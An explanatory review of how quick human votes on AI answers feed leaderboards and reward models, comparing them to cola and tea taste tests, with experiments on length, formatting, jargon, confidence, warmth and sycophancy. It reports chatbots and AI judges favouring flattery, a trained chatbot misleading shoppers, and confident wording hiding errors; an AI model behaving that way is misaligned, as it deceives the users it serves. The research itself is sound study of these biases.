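# Biases in brief human judgements of AI answers: first impressions, length, tone and flattery

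## How people's judgements of AI answers are collected and used

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text and then writes replies. Some requests have a right answer that a computer can check, but many do not, such as requests for a cover letter, a holiday plan or advice about a quarrel with a sister. For these, developers and researchers ask people which answers they prefer, then use the preferences to rank models and train new ones.

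Most of these judgements are quick. Someone reads an answer once, or exchanges a few messages, and gives a verdict that isn't informed by any later use. This is called a single-exposure judgement. Such judgements are easy to collect, and a popular website can gather hundreds of thousands of them. But they may favour qualities that please immediately (length, neat formatting, warmth, flattery) over qualities that show only later, such as being right. How far that happens, and whether the appeal lasts, depend a good deal on what people judge and when.

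### One vote, from prompt to leaderboard

On Arena, a public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and picks one. Users who can't decide can keep chatting with both models until they can, or vote "tie" or "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who describe this process in *Chatbot Arena*, built the site around a choice between two answers because they saw no way to hold a crowd of strangers to one grading standard.

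The format is a blind pairwise comparison. The models' names stay hidden until the voter chooses, so she cannot favour a brand she already trusts. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking.

Her vote counts towards a leaderboard, which lists a model once its rating has stabilised. That takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Under the same policy, companies can test unreleased models on the site under code names, and Arena gives them the conversation data to help them improve the models. Arena tells voters in *How It Works* that some of their feedback goes to developers. The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, which publishes its data openly and had released more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*,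 name model training as a direct use for the data. A vote about a carpet can therefore become a training example made up of the question, the answer she chose and the answer she rejected.

At no point does anyone try the advice on a carpet.

### What each kind of judgement leaves out

Users rarely react to AI answers, even when it takes only a single tap. In data from Meta's chatbot, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that about 0.1% of the model's messages received a heart. The lack of a heart on the rest is hard to interpret, because the user may have been bored, satisfied or no longer there. Reactions also depend on when a message comes in the conversation. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's social chat characters, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) noticed that users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and save it for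 the final concrete answer. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. A developer who relied too heavily on thumbs-up counts would therefore train the model to avoid useful questions.

Numerical ratings, say from one to five, record how good a rater thinks each answer is, so two bad answers can both get a one. But people use the scale differently, and one may give a four to an answer that another would give a three. Raters also judge only from what is on the screen, so they may give a confident false statement the same mark as a confident true one.

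Side-by-side choice avoids the problem of people using rating scales differently, but it doesn't show how good either answer is. A vote between two false answers looks the same as a vote between two true ones, unless the voter notices and says that both are bad. Termignon and colleagues concede that comparing two answers can hide factual completeness, safety and long-term usefulness. They add that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting instead.

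Conversations before a vote are usually very short. Chiang and colleagues report an average of 1.3 turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. In the French data, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, found that only 11.3% of some 137,000 votes came after more than one user message. Votes after a longer conversation should be better informed, since the voter can see how each model responds to a correction or keeps track of an earlier request. But these voters chose to continue, so their votes may differ from the rest for reasons unrelated to the extra reading.

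In all four methods, people judge an answer before acting on its advice, and nobody asks them again a month later whether they would still want answers like it.

### From votes to scores

A leaderboard has to turn many separate choices into one ranking, although most pairs of models have met only a limited number of times. Arena and compar:IA both use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that assigns each competitor a single strength score. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

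P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards one as A's lead grows. The computer searches for the set of scores that best fits all the votes.

If model A wins 64% of its votes against model B, leaving out ties, its odds of winning are 0.64/0.36, or about 1.78 to 1. The gap a − b is the natural logarithm of those odds, about 0.58. Leaderboards usually multiply this gap by 400/ln(10), or roughly 174, to make it resemble a difference in chess ratings, which gives almost exactly 100 points. On that scale, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Gaps add up, so if A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A's predicted win rate against C is about 76%, even if no voter has ever compared them.

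Only the differences between models' scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. So if every model on a leaderboard flattered its users equally, and voters responded to it equally, the flattery would not affect the ranking. A leaderboard can reveal a preference for a feature only if the models differ in it. Some sites include length and formatting in the calculation, a correction known as style control.

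### The same choices as training data

A leaderboard does not score individual answers, so developers use a reward model, a second model that learns from human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. It can score answers that no person has read. The formula is the same, except that a and b are now scores for two answers to one prompt. If the reward model scores the chosen answer one unit higher than the rejected one, it gives the person's actual choice a probability of 73%, and training adjusts the model only a little. If it scores the chosen answer one unit lower, that probability is 27% and the correction is larger. In preference training, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A shortcut called direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly on the chosen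 and rejected answers.

Individual choices are noisy data for training a reward model. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge which answer in each pair was more engaging. A reward model trained on one randomly picked verdict per pair matched a single annotator's choice 60% of the time, barely above the 59% before that training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, its accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. So the annotators did share a preference that the model could learn, though it barely showed in one person's verdict. But a reward model can't separate good reasons for a choice from bad ones. It learns whatever tends to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones, which is why Nie and colleagues filter the pairs they generate by differences in length and number of emoji. Training can then turn a slight bias in people's choices into a habit of the chatbot.

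### Length, format, tone and sycophancy

Length is the simplest feature to measure. Researchers usually count tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. A longer answer may be more complete, so preferring it is not necessarily a bias. Verbosity bias is a preference for the longer answer when the extra length adds nothing useful. Format is the visible layout, which chatbots mostly produce with markdown, a simple notation that the chat window displays as headings, bullet points and bold type. Zilinskas and colleagues count headings, list items, bold passages, code blocks and emoji. Longer answers usually contain more lists and bold type, so it is hard to tell whether a voter liked the length or the format.

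Tone is the attitude that an answer's wording conveys, which may be warm or cool, confident or hesitant, cheerful or preachy. Two answers can state the same facts in different tones. Researchers cannot measure most aspects of tone by counting features of the text, so they ask people to rate it or, increasingly, have another language model rate it.

Sycophancy is harder to define, because researchers have used the word for several behaviours. A definition that covers most of them is agreeing with, affirming or flattering the user beyond what the facts or the case warrant. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by their target and their openness. A model may defer to the user's position, for example by dropping a correct answer when the user objects, or it may cater to the user as a person, for example by praising a weak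 essay or endorsing unreasonable anger. It can do either openly or by quieter means, such as leaving out the counterargument or softening a criticism until it disappears. Forty-four of the papers cover models openly giving in on a checkable claim, while only one covers quiet deference to the user's abilities or character.

Ye and colleagues then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed widely about what it is. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, whereas merely deferential language averaged 0.21, close to neutral. This disagreement affects how models rank. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models abandon facts under pressure, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which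 tests validation and framing in personal advice. An experiment on flattery may therefore reveal little about whether people reward a model for giving in on facts, and vice versa.

### When a preference is a bias

A preference for long, warm, well-formatted answers is a bias only if it leads people to choices that fall short of some standard. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, counts a model's preference as a bias if it is systematic and human readers do not share it. This definition works for models, but human readers cannot be the standard when their own preferences are in question, so there are three other tests for them.

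One way to test whether style affects people's choices is to hold the useful content fixed, change the style, and see whether the choice changes. *Judging the Judges* did this on a small scale. Two people compared 30 pairs of answers, each with a markdown version and a plain prose version, and chose markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts. One chose it 63% of the time and the other exactly half the time. On a leaderboard, a steady 57% would give a model a meaningful lead of about 49 points over an otherwise equal rival, but 60 verdicts from two people are also compatible with no preference. Four of the five language models in the study preferred markdown much more strongly on the same pairs, by 17 to 40 percentage points.

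Another test is whether the judge would withdraw the choice after checking the facts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to learn about the products from a chatbot. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from one to five. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. A version of the chatbot trained on ratings given straight after the conversation scored 3.74 at first and 2.65 afterwards. Its regret rate, measured by letting buyers return the product, was 64%. A version trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome scored 3.69 and then 3.71, with a regret rate of 23%.

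The two chatbots received nearly the same first ratings, with the one that misled people very slightly ahead. This is strong evidence that an immediate rating can miss a serious fault, but weaker evidence about how ratings from real users shape real products. The chatbot was a small open model, a language model playing the customer supplied the feedback for its training, and the researchers, not the shoppers, set the requirement. The fact-checking test also has a weakness, since people may mark down honest advice that merely turned out badly.

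The remaining test is longer use. A preference fails it if the favoured feature wins a brief trial and then loses some or all of its advantage, as people say of sweeter colas. A drop in enjoyment is not enough, because enthusiasm for almost anything fades with repetition (psychologists call this habituation). Enjoyment of the feature has to fall more than enjoyment of the alternative over the same period. Ordinary company data offer only a rough substitute for this test. Han and colleagues looked at whether new users of Meta's chatbot were still active 8 to 14 days after their first visit. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of hearts a user gave on the first day went with 8% higher odds of staying. This is weak evidence against the idea that instant approval is meaningless, because people who like a product are likely both to give hearts and to come back, whatever the style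 of the answers.

There is a serious argument against treating style as a source of bias. A clear layout helps people find what they need, and kindness is part of a good reply to someone whose father has just died. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that better models may produce clearer structure as part of a better answer, so removing the effect of style may also remove some of the effect of quality. They cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which cues such as headings and emphasis improved what people remembered from teaching materials and how well they could apply it. The researchers acknowledge that learning from these materials is different from voting on AI answers. The finding suggests that formatting is more than decoration, but it does not show that bold type helps anyone choose the more accurate of two answers.

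The tests can give different results for the same choice. For example, two answers might explain how to reset a home router in the same twelve correct steps, one in a solid paragraph and the other as a numbered list with the button names in bold. Most people would presumably choose the list. By the first test that is a bias, because the steps are identical, unless "useful content" includes being easy to follow. Fact-checking gives no reason to withdraw the choice, since both answers are right. Longer use would probably favour the list as well, at least for someone reading the steps on a phone while handling the router, although the same person might tire of a chatbot that put every passing remark in numbered steps. A choice that changes with style alone proves that people respond to style, but showing that they chose badly requires evidence from fact-checking or longer use.

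## What taste tests show about one sip and longer use

The best-known example of a quick preference that supposedly did not last is the Pepsi Challenge. In 1975 Pepsi began setting up tables in American shopping centres, where shoppers tasted Pepsi and Coca-Cola from plain white cups and picked a favourite before learning which brand it was. More of them picked Pepsi, the sweeter of the two, and the company advertised the result. The test was much like a vote on Arena, in that it was a blind pairwise comparison and the judge left straight afterwards.

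Coca-Cola's lead over Pepsi had been slipping for 15 years, and the company responded with a sweeter formula, which The Henry Ford, an American museum, describes as Diet Coke without the artificial sweeteners. According to Coca-Cola's *New Coke*, a page of company history, nearly 200,000 consumers took part in the taste tests that favoured it. The Branding Journal, a marketing site, reports a margin of 53 to 47 in the second 100,000 tests. With that many tests the result can't be a fluke, but the margin is narrow, equivalent to a lead of about 21 points on an AI leaderboard.

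The company announced New Coke on 23 April 1985 and stopped making the old drink. By June its hotline was taking 1,500 calls a day, up from 400. The old formula returned as Coca-Cola Classic 79 days after the launch and was far outselling New Coke by the end of the year.

### Gladwell's claim and its rivals

In *Blink* (2005), a popular book about snap judgements, the journalist Malcolm Gladwell blamed the size of the sample. People taking a sip tend to favour the sweeter drink, he argued, but may find the same sweetness too much over a whole can. For the claim about whole cans, he relied on people in the food industry. Carol Dollard, who had worked on product development for Pepsi, told him that she had often seen a sip test give one result and a home test the opposite. She was in a good position to know, but she was recalling her experience rather than reporting figures. LitCharts' *Chapter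 5 Kenna's Dilemma*, a study guide to the book, mentions studies in which people took home a case of each cola and preferred Coke when drinking larger amounts, but it names none of them.

New Coke's failure isn't good evidence that people tire of sweeter drinks, because too much else changed at the same time. Coca-Cola says the tests missed the bond people felt with the old drink. Brand does affect cola preferences. *Sweet Sorrow* (Yglesias, 2013) describes a version of the Pepsi Challenge that the neuroscientist Read Montague ran with people in a brain scanner. Most preferred Pepsi when they didn't know which cola was which, but Coke was more popular when they did. Consumer NZ's *Pepsi beats Coke in blind taste test* (2024) reports a much smaller test in which Pepsi came top among 11 tasters, although nine had named a Coca-Cola drink as their favourite. Brand alone could therefore explain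 why Coke outsold Pepsi despite losing blind taste tests, even if nobody tired of sweetness.

Yglesias himself prefers Gladwell's explanation. He argues that New Coke had the same advertising behind it as old Coke, so it should have sold just as well if brand were what mattered. But this assumes the company could transfer the brand's appeal to a new drink, when many of its customers were attached to the old one and had just lost it. Company tests in the American South fit that reading, because the Coca-Cola name helped the new formula as long as nobody was taking the old one away. Mother Jones' *New Coke Didn't Fail. It Was Murdered* reports that Southern tasters preferred New Coke by 52 to 48 in blind tests, and that its support rose nine points when they learned which sample was which.

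A taste test at home differs from one at a stall in packaging as well as in how much people drink, because people at home see the can's colour and logo instead of a plain white cup. *The Role of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Sensory Factors in Sweetness Perception* (Wang, Mielby and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which visual details like these changed the taste itself. In one, people rated a strawberry mousse about 15% sweeter on a white plate than on a black one.

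The most direct evidence on whether New Coke's appeal wore off goes against Gladwell. After the launch, Coca-Cola surveyed people who had finished their cans, and according to Mother Jones they liked the drink about as much as the sip tests had suggested. However, people who dislike a drink are less likely to finish it, and a survey after one can doesn't show whether people would still like the drink after a whole summer. The magazine blames the failure on a loud minority who resented the change and swayed everyone else. Gay Mullins, the best-known protester, could not tell the two drinks apart in a televised test.

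### One taste against a whole portion

Food scientists have compared short and long tastings under better conditions. In *Laboratory hedonic ratings as predictors of consumption* (1999), Zandstra, de Graaf and colleagues gave 36 people yogurts with five levels of sugar, from 1% to 30% by weight. The participants judged the yogurts in four tests: tasting and spitting out, tasting and swallowing, eating a fixed 300 grams, and eating as much as they wanted. They liked the yogurt with 10% sugar best when they spat it out, and the one with 5.9% best in the other three tests.

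This supports half of Gladwell's claim. People did favour a much sweeter yogurt when they tasted it and spat it out. When they swallowed, they preferred a less sweet one, and their choice was the same after a single taste as after a whole bowl. Shoppers at Pepsi's tables presumably swallowed, so their test was closer to the single swallowed taste. The five sugar levels were far apart, though, so the experiment could have missed a smaller shift between one mouthful and a full portion.

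People do notice different things as they go through a portion. *Taste adaptation during the eating of sweetened yoghurt* reports that yogurt tasted less and less sweet as people ate it, but no less sour. Weerawarna, Godfrey and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of sipping method on sensory response to single and multiple sips*, tracked such changes more closely with milkshakes. Nine trained tasters took eight sips of each of six recipes that varied in fat, sugar and thickener. During every sip, they marked on a tablet when each of eight qualities, such as sweetness, creaminess and astringency (a dry feeling in the mouth), appeared and faded.

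The tasters found more differences between the milkshakes over eight sips than on the first sip alone. Some effects of the fat content appeared only at the sixth or seventh sip. As the sips went on, tasters reported sweetness less often and astringency more often just before swallowing. The experiment shows that tasters can miss differences on the first sip that they notice later. But the effects were mostly small, and nobody asked the tasters which milkshake they liked, so it doesn't show that any preference reversed.

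It also complicates the usual explanation, because if sweetness fades in the mouth during a serving, a sweet drink need not become more and more cloying. Weerawarna and colleagues suggest that sugar may build up in the saliva and make sweetness more noticeable after swallowing, so Gladwell's version could still be partly right. Alternatively, sweetness may mask other qualities at first, which become more noticeable as it fades.

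### Weeks and months of the same drink

All of these tests ended within one sitting. Chung and Vickers, two food scientists, followed people for longer in *Influence of sweetness on the sensory-specific satiety and long-term acceptability of tea* (2007). They first identified the sugar level participants liked best and a lower level for comparison. Over the next six weeks, one group drank tea at the best-liked level and another drank the less sweet tea. People who drank the less sweet tea came to like it more as they kept drinking it.

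The researchers also tested whether companies could replace a six-week test with a measurement that takes minutes. They measured sensory-specific satiety, which is the drop in liking for a food that a person has just been eating, compared with foods that she hasn't. It did not predict the rise in liking for the tea over the six weeks.

In a second experiment, *Long-term acceptability and choice of teas differing in sweetness* (2007), Chung and Vickers had 28 tea drinkers taste and rank six teas (three types, each at two levels of sweetness). The drinkers then came back for 20 sessions. At each one they chose a tea, drank it, and rated how much they liked it, how tired of it they were and how satisfied they were with their choice.

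Over the 20 sessions, people came to like the less sweet teas more and grew more tired of the sweeter ones. This is the closest match to the sweetness effect in any of these experiments. Yet people did not choose the less sweet teas more often. This may be because people choose whichever tea they like more, even if the difference is small. If someone's liking for a sweet tea falls from 8 to 7.5 out of ten while her liking for a less sweet one rises from 6 to 7, the gap shrinks by three quarters, but she still picks the sweet tea. Habit may also have played a part, and with 28 people a modest shift in choices could have gone unnoticed.

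Another problem is that people rated only the tea they had picked that day. If those who disliked the less sweet tea stopped picking it, its average rating would rise without anyone changing their mind. The six-week study found the same rise and is less open to this objection, because the researchers decided which tea each group drank.

The group averages hide large differences between people. Chung and Vickers describe four patterns of choice, including never switching, switching constantly and acquiring a liking for a tea. Initial liking significantly predicted later choices for about half the participants, but a single tasting would have been a poor guide to what the other half went on to drink.

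A much longer trial found less change in people's relative preferences. De Ruyter, Katan and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Sugar-Free Versus Sugar-Sweetened Beverages on Satiety, Liking and Wanting*, gave 203 Dutch schoolchildren a can of fruit-flavoured drink every day for 18 months. Half got sugar and half got artificial sweeteners, and neither the children nor the researchers knew who had which. On a five-point scale, the children with sugar liked their drink 0.4 points more at the start and 0.2 points more at the end, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The gap in how much they wanted the drink showed even less sign of changing (p = 0.97).

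Meanwhile, liking for both drinks fell, by 1.18 points among the children given sugar and by 1.04 among the others, although the flavour changed every two weeks. The similar falls show that nearly all of the decline was habituation, which affected both drinks. Without the comparison group, readers would have seen only that the sugared drink's score fell by about three times its original lead, and they might have concluded that its appeal was shallow.

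The trial is still a weak test of Gladwell's claim. The researchers designed the two drinks to taste alike, so the trial compared sugar with sweetener rather than a very sweet drink with a milder one. Dropouts may also have affected the result. Fifty-seven children stopped, most of them because they no longer liked the drink. Of these, 34 were among the 100 on the sugar-free version and 23 were among the 103 on sugar. Losing more of the children who disliked it would have raised the sugar-free drink's later scores. However, De Ruyter and colleagues got similar results when they left out the children who had stopped.

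### What the analogy predicts for AI answers

If flattery, length or cheerful formatting works like sweetness, people should prefer it on first reading, but less strongly as they keep using the chatbot. This could happen even if they never tire of flattery, because they might come to like a blunt chatbot more. In the tea studies, a growing liking for the plainer drink accounted for part of the change.

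People may keep choosing the flattering chatbot even after its lead in enjoyment has shrunk. How much people like a food is generally only loosely related to how much of it they eat. Čad, van der Kruijssen and colleagues, in *Three independent measures of sweet taste liking have weak and inconsistent associations*, found that measures of how much adults like sweetness are poor predictors of how much sugar and sweet food they eat. A company that counts only returning users could therefore miss a decline in how much they enjoy the answers. Researchers can look for such a decline in month-long trials by repeatedly asking people how much they enjoy the answers, as well as tracking what they do.

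*Sugar-Sweetened Beverages and Childhood Obesity* (2026) reports that an updated review of trials and cohort studies found no consistent evidence that sweet foods and drinks increase people's general liking for sweetness. This gives little support to the separate worry that a little flattery makes people want more. However, the studies varied a good deal in their methods, and praise may not work the same way as sweetness.

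Every can of cola is the same, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer each time and can change its style on request. Taste also fades partly because of what happens in the mouth, which has no equivalent in reading. But *Dealing with Consumer Differences in Liking during Repeated Exposure to Food* notes that researchers have also reported changes in liking with repetition for sights and sounds, which makes it more plausible that people could tire of a style of writing.

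The analogy with drinks is weakest on truth, because an answer can be false. Someone who ruins a carpet by following a chatbot's bad advice may think less of the chatbot that same afternoon, even if she has not tired of its tone. The misleading chatbot in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop lost favour in this way, without repeated use. A user who never discovers the mistake may not lower her opinion. If ratings of a flattering chatbot fall during an experiment, researchers therefore have to separate the effect of boredom with the flattery from the effect of discovering errors.

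In the Dutch trial, children given the sugared drink gained more body fat than those given the sugar-free one, and they liked their drink slightly more. The fat gain is a harm that nobody can taste, which makes it the closest parallel in the drink studies to a false answer from an AI.

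## Experiments that change an answer's style and keep its content

Researchers can test how much style alone sways people by taking an answer, writing a second version that differs in a single feature, such as length or confidence, and asking people which is better.

Suppose someone asks how to get candle wax off a tablecloth. The short version is "Let the wax harden and scrape off what you can. Then lay brown paper over the mark and press it with a warm iron." The long version is "The first thing to do is let the wax harden. Once it has hardened, go ahead and scrape off as much of it as you can. When you have finished scraping, lay some brown paper over the mark that is left, and then press the paper with a warm iron."

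The short and long versions give the same four steps in the same order, in equally plain and confident language, without lists or compliments. If people consistently preferred the long one, that would be verbosity bias. But if the long version also warned that a hot iron can melt polyester, people would have a good reason to choose it.

A judge's ignorance can also look like bias. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates bias from errors of knowledge, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36. The researchers test AI judges, which are language models that compare answers, and count only comparisons that the judge got right before they added the feature being tested. Without that precaution, a vote for a confident falsehood could reflect either a preference for confidence or ignorance of the facts.

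Researchers usually have a language model write the second version, but a model told to lengthen an answer may also tidy its grammar or change its tone, and a comparison with the original would pick up those changes too. *RATE* (2024) addresses this by rewriting twice and comparing the two rewrites. The first rewrite adds the feature, and the second takes it out again. Both versions have been through the model, so its unintended changes should largely cancel out. In tests on reward models, single and double rewriting gave significantly different estimates of how much a feature mattered.

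### Five features, 100 pairs each

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to test length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the answers. The researchers tested the first three features on 100 single-sentence questions from Arena. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions containing an opinion that an answer could agree with, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used 100 research questions about language technology, most of them written by people.

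Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. Judges could also call a tie, and had to explain each choice in writing. They came from Prolific, a site where people take part in research for pay, in every test except the one on vagueness. The questions in that test needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers did the judging. The vagueness result is therefore weaker evidence about people in general, because these judges knew what the experiment was for.

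The researchers ran the same pairs past four reward models:

| Altered version | How often people chose it | How often reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| More structured | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| More sycophantic | about 50% | slightly less often than people |
| Longer | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| More jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vaguer | much less often than the models | about 61% |

People liked structure, disliked jargon and preferred the shorter answer about two-thirds of the time, whereas critics of chatbot voting often assume that people prefer longer answers. Each percentage comes from roughly 90 pairs with a clear winner, so the margin of error is up to ten points either way. That is small enough to be confident about the preferences on structure, jargon and length. For sycophancy, a true rate of 40% or 60% would also fit the data.

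The preference for structure is far stronger than the slight preference for markdown in *Judging the Judges*. One possible reason is that GPT-4o was told to make the answer "more structured", so it could reorganise the material as well as add a list.

Judges often disagreed about length and flattery. The agreement scores that Bharadwaj and colleagues report imply that all three judges made the same choice in about 42% of the structure pairs, but in only 22% of the sycophancy pairs and 16% of the length pairs. Three people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time, or somewhat less often if some called ties. So the majority's preference for shorter answers was real but weak, and many people voted for the longer one.

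### How far the models departed from people

The researchers also report a "miscalibration rate", the percentage of pairs on which a model's choice differed from the human majority's. Choosing at random would give a rate of 50%. The reward models' rate averaged 39.4% across the five features. It was lowest for structure, at 12.6%, and highest for vagueness and jargon, where it was above 50%.

The reward models chose the jargon-heavy answer in slightly under half the pairs, so their score above 50% for jargon doesn't mean that they usually chose it. People rejected jargon in about four out of five pairs, and the few jargon-heavy answers they did like were often not the ones the models chose. On the jargon pairs, the models predicted human preferences no better than chance.

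The low score for structure is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the agreement comes from both sides nearly always choosing the structured version. Two judges who each picked that version at random 89.5% of the time would disagree on only about 19% of pairs. The models' disagreement rate, 12.6%, is lower than that.

People and reward models chose the flattering version about equally often, but they disagreed on 40.6% of the pairs. A developer who compared only the overall rates would miss this disagreement and wrongly conclude that the reward models respond to flattery as people do.

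Three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed most from people in judging length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. These models date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for their successors, but the results show that replacing human judges with AI ones can introduce a preference for flattery that the humans didn't have.

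The reward models' training data may be part of the explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the collection used to train all four. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the rewritten pairs. In ordinary answers, technical language often comes with expert knowledge, so people may have chosen those answers for the knowledge and put up with the language, while the reward models learned to favour the language itself. The researchers suggest that such differences may also arise because a feature becomes more noticeable when it is the main difference between two answers.

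As a remedy, they trained the reward models on examples in which the rejected answer had the feature and the preferred answer did not. To make these examples, they took training pairs where neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. With 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

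Most of the gain came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.7 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. Disagreement fell by 3.4 points for length and rose by 4.7 for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy, but with so few test pairs, these three changes could be due to chance. A rise for structure would make sense, because the new examples penalise a feature whether or not people like it. The method suits jargon, which people mostly reject. For structure, a developer would need examples of both helpful and unhelpful lists.

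The researchers also trained models to reduce bias toward length, jargon and vagueness together. These models chose the answer with jargon just over 23% of the time, close to the human rate, and the longer answer 45.2% of the time, still well above the human rate.

### Convincing answers that are wrong

An earlier experiment, reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), tested agreement with mistakes using 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, a language model wrote a paragraph correcting the mistake and another defending it. Five paid workers then chose between the two paragraphs without looking anything up, which gave 1,330 comparisons.

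The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, also usually gave a higher score to a correction that came with an explanation. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction was bare, such as "I don't think that's right", the sycophantic answer scored higher 95% of the time. The reward model may have been rewarding the explanation in that comparison, since a flat contradiction with no reasons is a poor answer even when it is true.

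The comparison also favoured the sycophantic answers, because the researchers told the model to deceive people subtly and picked the strongest sycophantic paragraph from 4,096 attempts. The experiment is therefore closer to a worst case than to an average conversation. Some of the supposed mistakes are also arguable. The hardest group in the appendix to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* includes the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, and the researchers accept that a few of their misconceptions may be true.

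More importantly, the workers didn't necessarily hold the mistaken beliefs. They were judging an answer to someone else, so the experiment measured how well people can tell a good argument from a misleading one. A worker could choose wrongly because of what Zhou and colleagues call an error of knowledge, without any preference for being agreed with.

Sharma and colleagues found more direct evidence of this preference in 15,000 existing comparisons of ordinary answers. An answer that matched the user's beliefs was more likely to win, and this was consistently among the best predictors of people's choices. Truthful answers were also more likely to win. The effects were small, though, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

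Two papers from November 2026 make that evidence look even weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human comparisons and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the biggest gaps often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested models at successive stages of training and found that preference training often added little or no sycophancy, because most of it was already present before that stage.

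### Confidence and caution

Confident wording can make errors harder to notice, even for people who are looking for them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models answer the same kinds of request under different hidden instructions, including one to be authoritative and persuasive and one to be cautious and uncertain. Paid raters, who were told to check claims on Google or Wikipedia, then marked factual errors. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers themselves.

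Raters reported factual errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers, and the researchers found them in 24.6%. For the cautious answers, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. The assertive answers therefore contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, by the researchers' count, but raters reported errors in them less than a third as often. Answers written without special instructions fell in between, at 4.3% and 20.3%.

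These were new answers, not rewrites, so the content changed along with the tone. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. One model's cautious answer to a question about making sloe gin warned of limited knowledge and gave instructions for ordinary gin. The researchers themselves checked only about 60 answers of each kind, or fewer after excluding refusals. The cautious answers still drew more complaints, although their length and smaller number of claims should have led to fewer. Tone is the most likely explanation, but the experiment didn't compare the same error in confident and cautious wording.

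Raters also gave higher overall quality scores to answers that sounded more assertive (a correlation of 0.68). This is harder to interpret, because a confident tone is more justified in a good answer.

Cautious wording can improve people's judgement while making them think less of the answer. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read records of a puzzle task in which a worker reported back after being told to place a piece. Only 36% of the placements were correct. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated correctness at 77.6 on average after reading a generic message, 67.3 after one that described the placement, and 56.1 after a hedged one.

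People who saw the generic message rated correct and incorrect placements almost the same. Those who saw the hedged message rated correct placements 27.7 points higher, about the same gap as among people who could see the puzzle board. An exploratory "self-hedged" version produced a gap of only 8.8 points, so adding hedges isn't enough, and they presumably have to appear where the mistakes are. The least informative message would have won a vote based on these ratings.

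In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people received AI advice with one of two kinds of explanation or with none. The explanations had no detectable effect on people's confidence in their own decisions, which averaged 5.78 and 5.70 out of 7 with the two kinds of explanation and 5.78 without. Confidence rose by about a quarter of a point when the AI's certainty was high, a small but statistically clear effect.

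### Warmth and emojis

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) varied the warmth of a chatbot's answers and kept their content the same. Its 199 participants answered six factual multiple-choice questions, each shown with the chatbot's answer, which was wrong for three of the six. One group saw neutral answers, and the other saw the same answers rewritten with emojis and emotional words, always beginning "Amazing question!" and ending with an offer to explore the topic further. All participants could ask the chatbot more questions or check other sources, and they earned a small bonus for accuracy.

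When the chatbot was wrong, people using the warm version had about twice the odds of choosing its answer (p = 0.030). But the warm version had no significant effect on how many questions people got right or on whether they checked other sources. The number of correct answers need not fall when more people follow the chatbot's errors, because each question had four options and someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could easily choose another wrong one.

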